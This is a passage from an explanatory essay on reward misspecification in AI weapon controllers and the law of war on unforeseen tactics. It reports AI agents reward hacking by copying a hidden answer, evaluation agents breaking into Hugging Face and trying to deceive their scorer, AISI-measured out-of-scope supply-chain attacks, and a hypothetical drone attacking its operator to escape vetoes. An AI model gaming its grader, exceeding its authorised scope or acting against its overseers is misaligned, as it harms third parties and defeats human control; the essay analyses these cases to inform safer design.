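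A later version that used a learned policy to evade missiles would have no one in the cockpit to be thrown about by an outside turn, so its designers could allow a wider range of manoeuvres. It would also have no safety pilot. The X-62A carried two people who could feel the aircraft move, see the other jet and switch off the agent. An operator on the ground would need a working radio link to switch it off, and an enemy would have strong reason to jam that link.

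## From an imagined rogue drone to real agents acting outside their scope

An operator who can stop an uncrewed aircraft by radio may also stop it from earning reward. In 2023 several news outlets reported on a US Air Force simulation that never took place, in which a drone was said to have attacked its operator for this reason. Since then, however, general-purpose AI agents have attacked real computer systems outside their assigned tasks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute has begun to measure how often agents try to do this.

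### The drone that attacked its operator

*Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023) summarised two days of talks at the Royal Aeronautical Society's May 2023 summit in London, including one by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. Willison (2023) quoted the controversial passage. In it, a simulated drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final "go" or "no-go". Training had reinforced destroying the sites as the preferred option. The drone then treated the no-go decisions as interference with its mission and attacked the operator.

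Gizmodo Australia reported soon afterwards that Hamilton and the Society were retracting the story. In the Society's correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces, Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" and calls the simulation a "thought experiment" from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he says, adding that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome is plausible. He also says the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated. The story is therefore not evidence of how a trained system behaves, but it illustrates how a reward can go wrong.

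Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone carries ten missiles and earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys. The operator vetoes four of the strikes. If the drone obeys, it scores 60. If it fires its first missile at the operator and the vetoes stop, it can destroy nine sites and score 90. A penalty for hitting the operator would have to exceed 30 points to make obedience score higher. If the operator vetoed eight strikes, obedience would earn only 20 points, and the penalty would have to exceed 70. The designers might also forget to penalize destroying the radio mast, which would stop the vetoes just as well.

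A better reward would count only the strikes that the operator had approved, and treat silence as a refusal. An obedient drone would still earn 60 points, but one that began by killing its operator would earn none. The original reward omitted authorisation, and penalising particular ways of escaping a veto doesn't add it. Even the better reward depends on what the software accepts as approval, because a drone that could generate the approval signal itself would score more by doing so.

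Hamilton's claim that the outcome is plausible holds for the reward but is weaker for the drone's ability to attack its operator. In the story, a human makes the final decision on each strike, yet the drone fires at the operator without human approval, so the weapon evidently had no lock that only a human could release. The programmers would also have had to put the operator on the simulator's map, let a missile destroy that position, and make the vetoes stop afterwards. A policy trained without a destructible operator would have had no chance to learn that attacking one increases its reward.

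### An agent that copied the answer

Specification gaming, or earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose, does happen in trained agents. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documents a case in an August 2026 technical report. The agent was a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text, and OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train it further to carry out computer tasks. It had to recreate a piece of software it could not see, but it could send test inputs to the original and compare the outputs with its own.

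The agent found a flaw in the test set-up that gave it access to the original, which it copied into its answer. The exact match earned a positive reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. Before acting, the agent had written in its reasoning that there might be "a grading integrity issue", but then decided that it only needed to solve the task.

OpenAI wanted to train an agent that could rebuild software, and copying did not serve that purpose. The imaginary drone also defeats its designers' purpose, because they wanted it to destroy the sites that the operator approved. OpenAI concedes that hidden shortcuts are often what it wants from an intelligent agent, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

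The company compares such behaviour with the racing boat that went round in circles collecting points. The boat could only steer, so the worst it could do was fail to finish the course, whereas the software agent could also tamper with the system that was testing it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during an evaluation that did not involve Hugging Face.

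The evaluation used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it, then retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers and intended each to work alone, without the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities. Much of the later activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

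*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the main outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service that was not meant for this, and about 700 joined the attack. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model OpenAI included in the evaluation.

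Many of the agents had impossible tasks, though ExploitGym's developers had not intended this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the discussions.

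The agents soon found a way to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive or alter the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to be looking for information about the scorer more than for the answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions online. The two explanations overlap, since either kind of information might have helped an agent get a passing score.

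Neither explanation involves malice towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on because of the goal.

OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own commands on parts of Hugging Face's production system, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. They later broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems.

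The attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because they already had the flag and OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they had obtained it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The reward in this evaluation therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour, and earlier training explains more of it. OpenAI found that agents had earned reward for probing and getting round the limits of their surroundings, and that they did so increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the internal model. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting program similarly kept a habit of breaking off early, which it had learned when both aircraft had ten times the normal health.

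The counts are less exact than they look. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse them. The team did not examine the earlier incidents in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

The attack shows that OpenAI failed to recognise what its agents were doing, not that it tried to stop them and could not. Its staff had investigated an alert about similar activity on June 27 and advised that the evaluation could continue. The company did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after the main intrusion.

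### How often agents leave their scope

One incident cannot show how common such behaviour is. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, before its public release. AISI counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assigned scope. The agents worked in a simulation with no live targets, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the findings, which AISI published that September.

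Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then gave the agents stricter instructions that limited the scope to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A drone rewarded only for approved strikes would have the same weakness if its software treated an ambiguous reply as approval.

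These rates apply to one kind of scenario with the filters off. AISI says the main limitation is that a model may behave differently once it notices signs of a simulation. OpenAI reports that, in its own evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings may be correct, because a model can follow restrictions more often overall and still break one particular kind more often. The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% still undermines any assumption that newer models will automatically stay within their scope.

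AISI also had an incident outside simulation. It reviewed 122 runs of a cyber evaluation and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of them. Two of the actions came from a single run with GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to AISI's summary of the incident, the actions targeted real people and organisations.

The agents in those runs had live internet access so that they could download tools. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems that were off limits, but included no rules for using the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Like the drone's designers, the testers had a limit in mind that they did not state.

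Clearer instructions and supervision seem to help a great deal. In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products.

### A wide choice of methods inside a closed network

In December 2026 AISI reported a test in which agents surprised the testers without harming anyone. The agents had to take administrative control of part of a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave them only this objective. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen agents do in its earlier simulated networks.

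Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An observer who knew this record would have been confident that either Astra model would succeed, but could not have listed the steps it would take. These unforeseen means were also valuable to the testers, who wanted to know whether the models could get in and learned what they could do.

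Internet access was off throughout. The agents could use many methods inside the simulated network, but none affected anyone outside it.

A configuration error in this test gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended. In July, OpenAI had likewise meant its agents to have no internet access, but an internal service for installing software gave them a way to reach it. A system's range of actions includes anything its designers allow by mistake.

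### What a dogfight policy can reach

A dogfight policy's possible actions are easier to establish. Ten or fifty times a second, the policy outputs a few numbers that set the stick, throttle and trigger. The flight software treats each number only as a control position, so the policy cannot read a paper about its scoring, send a message or use someone else's password, however long it trains.

A controller with a narrow range of actions can still surprise people, because even a short list of commands allows an enormous number of sequences. But each sequence is only a flight path with some shots along it, so the narrow range limits the kinds of surprise much more than the number of surprises.

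It also limits how far the consequences of a surprise can spread. In a hypothetical fight, an aircraft flies at 800 feet per second, or about nine miles in a minute, and its bullets remain dangerous for two miles. Everything it can hit in that minute lies within about 11 miles of where it started, apart from falling wreckage and whatever the opponent hits. Before the flight, engineers can list the towns and air routes inside that circle and choose a stretch of sea where there are none. No such circle exists for an agent that has reached the internet. OpenAI's agents, for example, got into Hugging Face systems in four regions.

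The agents' range of actions also grew as they worked. They write computer commands, and one command can produce a tool, an account or a password that makes further commands possible. If each computer an agent entered held the passwords to two more, the tenth round of break-ins would open 1,024 new ones. A dogfight policy's range of actions stays fixed. If the stick has ten settings on each of its two axes, the throttle has ten and the trigger has two, the policy has the same 2,000 combinations throughout the fight.

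Time limits the surprise as well. The agents worked for days, while a fight in the AlphaDogfight Trials ended after 300 seconds at most.

A policy's observations further limit its behaviour. Heron's program received the positions of two aircraft and no information about an operator, so it could not have learned to target one. Missing information can also cause accidents. A policy with no information about airliners will fly through an airliner's path if that is the best way to get behind its opponent.

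### What carries over to a weapon controller

The 29.2% figure does not apply to a dogfight policy. Astra had learned from text how software projects, reviewers and tests work, and it used that knowledge to choose targets nobody had mentioned. A dogfight policy has no such knowledge and cannot try to understand its scorer the way the July agents apparently did.

Two of the safeguards that worked for the agents would not work for the policy. Engineers cannot lower its violation rate by rewriting its instructions, because it does not read any. Investigators who wanted to know why it turned left would find no written reasoning, only the numbers in its network. Restricting a weapon controller's actions therefore has to provide some of the protection that instructions and monitoring can provide for a language model.

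Habits learned in training are a closer parallel. OpenAI's agents kept probing the limits of their surroundings in an evaluation that gave them no points for it, because probing had earned reward in training. Similarly, a dogfight policy rewarded for a manoeuvre that exploits an error in the simulator's physics may try that manoeuvre in a real aircraft and could lose control. Correcting the error in the final test would reveal the habit, but the policy would need retraining to remove it.

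A controller can also face an impossible task. In a fight scored +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, suppose a policy has a 5% chance of winning if it attacks. If the rules count leaving the fight as a loss, attacking has an expected score of 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.90, against −1 for leaving, so training favours the attack. If leaving scores 0, training favours leaving. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up, and the company lists the lack of a safe exit among the causes of the incident. Designers can give a weapon controller a safe exit by scoring withdrawal higher than the expected score of a fight it will probably lose.

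Human supervision like AISI's would work badly in air combat because the fighting is so fast. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert, which is quick for a computer intrusion, but an aircraft could fight a dozen maximum-length AlphaDogfight matches in that time.

### When the range becomes wider

A controller's narrow range of actions is a weaker reason to expect little harm than to expect few surprises. A controller that can only fire or hold fire can still kill. Shooting down the wrong aircraft near a border takes no unusual ability and might start a war. Even if designers can list every action available to a controller, they still have to consider what each could do at the worst place and time.

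The range also expands with every addition to the aircraft. Long-range missiles would greatly enlarge the 11-mile circle. If a data link let a policy send target positions to other drones, one aircraft's mistake could cause another to aim at the wrong target. If the link also carried free-form messages, a team of policies could develop signals that its designers had not planned, although with a far smaller vocabulary than the July agents had.

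The largest expansion would come from putting a general-purpose agent above the flying policies, for example to plan a mission and assign targets. The policies would still command only stick, throttle and trigger, but the agent would decide where they flew and whom they fought. If the agent also had access to a headquarters network, the evidence from July and from AISI would apply to it much more directly than the evidence from the dogfights. Blocking its access to that network would restore part of the bound, provided someone tested whether the block worked.

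Hamilton's imaginary drone falls between the dogfight policy and the general-purpose agent. It chooses targets on the ground, exchanges messages with its operator and can fire at that operator. A hardware lock that the policy could not alter, and that released each missile only on the operator's signal, would have prevented the missile attack, because no operator would approve it. The drone could still have flown into the control station, so it would also need run-time assurance, the separate override that engineers use on test aircraft, to keep it out of a closed area around the station.

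## What the law of war and weapons policy require of unforeseen tactics

A lock that releases missiles only on an operator's signal would stop a drone from firing at targets nobody approved. The drone would still choose how to attack approved targets, and the law of war also regulates that choice. For example, a pilot may shoot down an enemy bomber, but not by pretending to surrender and then opening fire.

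Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It limits the right to choose "methods or means" of warfare, and methods include tactics. The United States and Türkiye, among others, have not joined the treaty, but customary law contains many of the same rules and binds states whether or not they have joined.

### Four duties that limit tactics

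*Distinction* requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The rule also covers tactics that nobody can aim at such targets, because the Protocol bans attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires.

*Proportionality* applies when an attack on a military objective will also harm civilians. The expected harm must not be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer, gives two easy cases in *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*. Most military leaders would agree that killing one enemy soldier on the roof of an orphanage does not justify bombing the orphanage. At the other extreme, an army that refused every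 attack that might kill even one civilian would lose. He writes that people end up agreeing to disagree about the cases in between.

The duty to take *precautions* applies most directly to tactics. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel an attack if they learn that it would break the rules. A proportionate tactic can still be unlawful. Even if three civilian deaths would not be excessive, the attacker must use another feasible tactic if it would achieve the same result with none.

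The ban on *perfidy* protects trust in the law. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by leading them to believe that the law protects someone, with the intent to betray that belief. Its examples include feigning surrender, incapacity from wounds and civilian status. Ruses such as camouflage, decoys and mock operations remain lawful because they do not exploit the enemy's respect for the law. The learned feints and the bait-and-flank tactic in the drone and fighter simulations are ruses of this kind.

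Designers who score only outcomes can include part of the law of war in a reward. A simulator can count dead civilians, and even a rough count bears on proportionality. Perfidy is harder to score because a treacherous attack and a lawful one can have the same outcome, such as one enemy aircraft shot down and nobody else hurt.

### Reviewing a tactic that nobody has seen

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review any "new weapon, means or method of warfare" that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A lawyer can therefore review a tactic before it is used, but only if someone has noticed it.

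If a policy uses an unlawful tactic in one of every 2,000 simulated fights, there is about a 39% chance that a reviewer's sample of 1,000 fights includes it (1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰). A 95% chance would require about 6,000 fights, and someone would still have to recognise the tactic in the recordings. Even a rare tactic can matter, because an enemy who discovers what provokes it could provoke it in every fight.

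Reviewers could have engineers search for such a tactic deliberately, much as KataGo's attackers searched for its weaknesses. The engineers could reward a simulated opponent each time it provokes the policy into breaking a rule, then show the results to a lawyer. This search finds only violations that the simulator can detect, but it is a much better use of test time than running thousands of similar fights.

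It is also unclear when a state has "adopted" an unforeseen tactic. A force that sees a tactic in testing and leaves it in the trained policy has arguably adopted it. If the tactic first appears in combat, nobody has chosen it, and the reviewers who approved the aircraft and its gun did not consider it. A cautious reviewer would treat the tactic as a new method of warfare and suspend the approval until the new review is complete.

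Countries differ in how seriously they take reviews. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records Ukraine's delegate saying at talks in Geneva that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none.

### The head-on gun attack

The attack that won the AlphaDogfight Trials would be lawful in most wars. An enemy fighter is a military objective, its pilot is a combatant, and the law of war has no rule about how close two aircraft may come. The 500-foot minimum that the attack would have broken comes from training rules, which protect a force's own crews and aircraft. Even deliberate ramming would not be unlawful merely because it recklessly endangered the attacker's own aircraft.

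The presence of civilians below could change that judgement. A pass within 100 feet sometimes ends in a collision, which drops the wreckage of two jets on whatever is below. This hardly matters over open sea, but over a city the attacker may have failed in the duty to take precautions if an attack from behind would have worked just as well with less risk of a collision.

The enemy pilot could also eject. The Protocol forbids attacks on people parachuting from an aircraft in distress, but each simulated fight in the trials ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero. A policy trained that way is never exposed to situations where it should stop firing at an opponent it has just beaten.

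A reviewer would want to know how often the attack leads to a collision, what lies below the area where the aircraft will fight, and whether the policy can detect an ejection. The reviewer can learn all of this without predicting the individual turns. A force could approve the attack without understanding why the policy uses it, provided it kept the fights over water and disabled the gun when the opponent was plainly out of action.

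### A feint that imitates surrender or distress

A drone that turns sharply towards an enemy and then escapes the other way has performed a mock attack, which is a lawful ruse. The same drone might learn that guards hold their fire when it descends slowly as if obeying an order to land. If it then shoots at them, it has exploited their belief that they had to accept a surrender.

If the drone merely flies away, it has not broken the ban on perfidy, which covers killing, injuring and capturing. Other rules apply whether or not anyone dies. For instance, a drone must not display the red cross to escape.

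The law is less clear on feigned distress. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), a non-binding restatement of the law of naval warfare by legal experts, classifies launching an attack while sending a false distress signal as perfidy. A drone that wobbles as if damaged sends no such signal and has no crew aboard. The law does not require anyone to hold fire on a broken machine, so the wobble looks more like a lawful ruse, although the answer could differ if the enemy reasonably believed that people were aboard.

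Perfidy also requires an intent to betray, and a trained policy has no intent in the legal sense, so lawyers would have to look for it in people. A commander who has seen the false surrender in test recordings and sends the drone out to use it has that intent. But if nobody knew about the tactic, there may be no one who intended to deceive the guards it killed. This gap arises only because the tactic was unforeseen, and a thorough search before deployment narrows it by making someone aware of the tactic.

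If designers make the simulation realistic by having guards always respect a surrender, as the law requires, the policy can exploit their restraint by faking one. Designers could remove this incentive by scoring any surrender signal as a real surrender, so that a policy that sends one loses the fight. Having the guards ignore surrenders would also remove it, but this is a worse solution because a policy trained against such guards might perform badly against a lawful enemy. The scoring rule works only for signals on the designers' list, and a slow descent can be a signal in one place and an ordinary landing in another.

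To detect this tactic, a reviewer has to know how the drone wins as well as how often. The reviewer could run the replay test for feints with guards who ignore every sign of surrender. If the drone's win rate falls sharply against these guards, the reviewer should look at what it was doing just before the original guards stopped firing.

### A strike that uses a hospital as a diversion

Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War*, imagines an attack on a factory. The AI system chooses a strike whose secondary explosions will also damage a nearby hospital, so firefighters will go to the hospital and the factory will burn. If the operator knows only that the target is a factory and the strike will probably succeed, they have no reason to refuse.

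If the factory makes munitions, it is a military objective, so the strike has a lawful purpose. But the hospital and its patients have special protection, and the plan depends on harming them. A commander who knowingly chose the plan because of that harm would struggle to call it incidental, since the plan would work less well without it. Even if the law judged the attack only by its point of aim, which is the factory, the plan would still fail the duty to take precautions whenever another feasible strike would destroy the factory with less harm.

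The law judges proportionality and precautions by what the attacker expected or could reasonably have found out, so an operator who received no information about the hospital might escape personal blame. An operator who could have checked a map but did not has a weaker defence. In either case, the state remains responsible for what its armed forces do.

Invented numbers show why a penalty for civilian deaths does not solve the problem. Suppose that an ordinary strike has a 0.80 chance of destroying the factory and kills two civilians on average, while the diversion has a 0.90 chance and kills 30. Let each death cost c points and the factory be worth one:

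ordinary strike: 0.80 − 2c
diversion: 0.90 − 30c

At c = 0.01, the ordinary strike scores 0.78 and the diversion 0.60, so the planner chooses the ordinary strike, which is lawful. If better air defences cut that strike's chance of success to 0.50 but leave the diversion unaffected, the scores become 0.48 and 0.60, and the planner chooses the diversion and sets the hospital on fire. A penalty per death crudely approximates proportionality, which allows a greater advantage to outweigh more incidental harm, but the rule of distinction prohibits targeting patients however large the advantage.

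A cap on deaths fails for a related reason. Schuller offers "do not kill more than five civilians" as a goal that a machine can use, in contrast to "do the right thing". A diversion that killed four patients would satisfy this cap and still be unlawful, whereas four unavoidable deaths inside the factory might be lawful.

A better correction is to stop rewarding the diversion. If the simulated fire brigade always goes to the factory, the planner gains nothing by damaging the hospital, and even a small penalty per death will make the ordinary strike score higher. The designers would have to anticipate that the planner could exploit the firefighters' response, but a reviewer could help find such dependencies by removing each nearby civilian object from the simulation in turn. If a plan becomes less likely to succeed when the hospital is removed, it needs an explanation.

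A real strike had a similar result but a different cause. *Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz, discusses an attack on a school during a campaign in which the US military used AI tools to process intelligence. A preliminary US investigation concluded that the strike relied on outdated information about the building, although publicly available satellite images showed a sports field beside it. The strike was closer to a malfunction than to Maoz's scenario, although the reply calls the two close, because the remedy is to check the data. In Maoz's factory strike, the plan would be just as unlawful if all the data were correct.

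### Predictable effects or predictable behaviour

Rules written for autonomous weapons mostly require people to foresee a weapon's effects, and are less strict about foreseeing its manoeuvres. The clearest American text is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

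Testing under the Directive has to show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions and against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. The Directive's main concern is the "unintended engagement", which it defines by who or what the weapon hits, including unacceptable collateral damage. If testers judge by that definition, the head-on gun attack passes if it hits the intended aircraft within the intended area. But they could also read "functions as anticipated" strictly enough to exclude any surprising maneuver.

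The Directive addresses system behaviour mainly by incorporating the department's ethical principles for AI, which require that people be able to switch off a system that displays unintended behaviour. It also requires new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates, which would cover a controller that engineers retrain after approval.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, took a stricter position in May 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use. This position also concerns effects, but requiring users to explain them goes further, because to explain why a hospital burned, someone has to know what role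 the hospital played in the controller's plan.

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the government experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems, would prohibit using such a weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It recommends restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements to control the weapon's effects. These restrictions would limit the damage a dogfight policy could do, but they would not make its turns predictable.

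The draft also says that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during use. The policies in the AlphaDogfight Trials would have met this condition because they were frozen before the fights, but they still surprised people. States should review later modifications that significantly affect targeting or the anticipated effects. A retrained policy that flies quite differently but selects the same targets might not need review.

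Delegates argued over behaviour more directly in September 2026, when several wanted the text to require systems to be predictable, explainable and traceable. According to the United Nations transcript, the British delegate replied that none of these terms has a distinct legal meaning, and proposed that a system's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to the people deciding on its development and use. Australia thought a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure lawful effects. Neither proposal would require a pilot to foresee each manoeuvre. The chair's revised draft, introduced on September 3, required only that systems be capable of being understood. According to the United Nations record of that day, he explained that actual understanding is hard to ensure.

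Türkiye went further in the other direction. According to the United Nations transcript of September 4, it stated that one provision on human control did not preclude autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters authorised by a person. This position would leave most evasive manoeuvres to the controller. It could also permit the false surrender, which a drone might well use to protect itself, unless the authorised parameters excluded it.

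The emphasis on effects works for the gun attack, whose legal risks are collisions, wreckage and stray fire, and for the factory strike, where the concern is damage to a hospital. It works poorly for the feint, because a guard's death is the same effect whether he dies in an open attack or after accepting a false surrender. Only the drone's behaviour separates a lawful killing from perfidy. The draft's general requirement to comply with the law of war covers the false surrender, but its detailed measures on targets, time and area would not detect it.

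The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The chair's explanation on September 4 suggests that it may not cover a weapon sent against a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as one particular formation. A controller ordered to shoot down that formation could still invent the false surrender. The general law would apply, but any extra safeguards in a new instrument might not.

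### The outcome in November 2026

The experts' final report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as an agreement among 128 countries. The conference ended early on November 21. It gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

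*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The Red Cross said that states had missed an opportunity and again urged them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Until states reach an agreement, the proposed standard of predictable effects has political weight but adds no legal duty. Türkiye had already insisted that "must" in the September text only restated each state's existing obligations.

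Existing law still governs all three tactics. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) makes the same point about autonomous weapons generally. If a state fields a drone that kills by faking surrender, the state cannot defend itself by pointing out that talks in Geneva have produced no treaty on drones.

### Predicting that a controller will comply

Schuller proposes a test that needs no new treaty. He argues that the law forbids creating a system whose authorities and capabilities are so extensive that nobody can reasonably predict whether forces can use it lawfully. *Capabilities* are physical, such as sensors, weapons and the ability to loiter. *Authorities* come from the software and include what the system may decide and whether it may learn during use. Schuller considers the two in combination, so a policy with wide freedom to manoeuvre may pass the test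 if it controls a gun over the sea but fail if it controls bombs over a city.

He gives an uncrewed submarine that hunts enemy submarines as an example of an easy case. He thinks the environment makes the legal standards simpler to meet and allows the goal to be expressed in numbers. A surprising approach to the target would raise few legal questions there. He expects machines to do much worse where the legal standard rests on subjective judgement, as with unnecessary suffering, and he accepts that restricting them to easily measured tasks is a military disadvantage. He counts the ability to make "completely unpredictable decisions at speeds no human can match" among AI's advantages.

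Schuller also writes that lawyers should care more about a weapon's effects than about the process that leads to them. This is a sensible way to save effort when assessing distinction and proportionality. It conflicts with his own test when applied to perfidy, because a reviewer cannot predict whether a weapon will comply with a rule about deception without examining how it deceives.

Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, adopts Schuller's test but goes further, arguing that if a learning weapon's compliance with the law is reasonably predictable, the law does not also require human control while it operates. Reinforcement learning can find solutions "unconstrained by human capacities and preconceptions", and requiring a person to approve every attack could prevent a future weapon from sparing civilians better than people do. Hua therefore wants states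 to reconsider blanket requirements for prior approval or a permanent human override.

Under Vingean uncertainty, people can be confident of the result a system will achieve without being able to predict its actions. Here, the expected result also includes obeying the law. Confidence in lawful conduct would need its own evidence. If a dogfight policy has learned only to shoot down its opponent, its success is not evidence that it will act lawfully, however reliable that success is.

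Hua therefore goes further than Schuller, arguing that because designers can train a program to optimise a goal, they should aim for the best achievable compliance rather than a merely reasonable level. If two planners have equal military value, but one attacks lawfully 99.2% of the time and the other 99.9%, both might count as reasonably predictable. Over 1,000 attacks, the first would commit about eight violations and the second about one, so on Hua's view the force should use the second.

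The demand is attractive but depends heavily on measurement. A planner trained to minimise *recorded* civilian deaths could learn to attack where its sensors are poor, because fewer deaths would be recorded there. Its measured compliance would improve while the actual harm increased. Detecting this would require an independent casualty count based on information the planner does not receive, and such counts are slow and incomplete in war.

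Hua also assumes a weapon that keeps learning as it operates. Such a weapon is harder to predict than one with a frozen policy, which engineers can test as often as they like, knowing that the same policy will be deployed.

### Soldiers, dogs and unstated limits

Armies tolerate surprising tactics from people and often reward them. Under the doctrine of *mission command*, an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them work out how. A lieutenant who takes a bridge by a route that nobody at headquarters considered will probably receive praise. The officer cannot inspect the lieutenant's brain, and the lieutenant may not know where the idea came from. Armies also use dogs to search buildings and attack people, although dogs cannot explain what they do. By this argument, it is inconsistent to require machines to be more transparent than the soldiers and dogs that commanders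 already rely on.

Nathan Wood supports part of this argument in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024). He contends that explainability mainly benefits the people who design and troubleshoot a system, and is far less useful to those who operate it. He considers good teamwork between people and machines more important, and warns that an explanation may give users unwarranted confidence. A pilot who has worked with a controller for months may know better when to rely on it than one who reads its explanations during a fight. But the factory strike shows that an explanation is useful earlier, when the plan is reviewed. A reviewer is closer to Wood's troubleshooter than to his operator, and has time to find out why the plan works.

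The comparison with the lieutenant leaves out the limits that soldiers bring from ordinary life and training, which apply even in situations that no order mentions. Nobody has to tell the lieutenant not to burn down a hospital to distract the defenders. A planner has only the limits that its designers put into the reward, the data or the restraints around it, and Maoz's scenario arises because they left one out.

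Soldiers can also use their initiative to stop an operation. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, an American helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between US troops and fleeing villagers and got some of the villagers to safety. His superiors had not planned for this, and it served no military objective in his orders. Training a policy only to complete its mission does not reward it for finding tactics of this kind.

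The same massacre shows how unreliable shared limits can be, since the soldiers there had them and still killed hundreds of civilians. A court martial convicted only one man, Lieutenant William Calley. Comparisons between machines and soldiers should reflect how real soldiers behave, as Hua's does in suggesting that learning weapons might reduce casualties. The possibility of a trial still influences what most soldiers do, but it cannot deter a controller's learned policy.

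The law keeps responsibility for unforeseen tactics with people. The GGE on LAWS draft states that responsibility cannot pass to machines and that weapons must operate within a responsible chain of command. Simpson would place most of the responsibility on the institution that authorised the system. Either way, somebody has to answer for a tactic they did not choose, which is reasonable only if they had a fair chance to discover it or limit the damage it could do.

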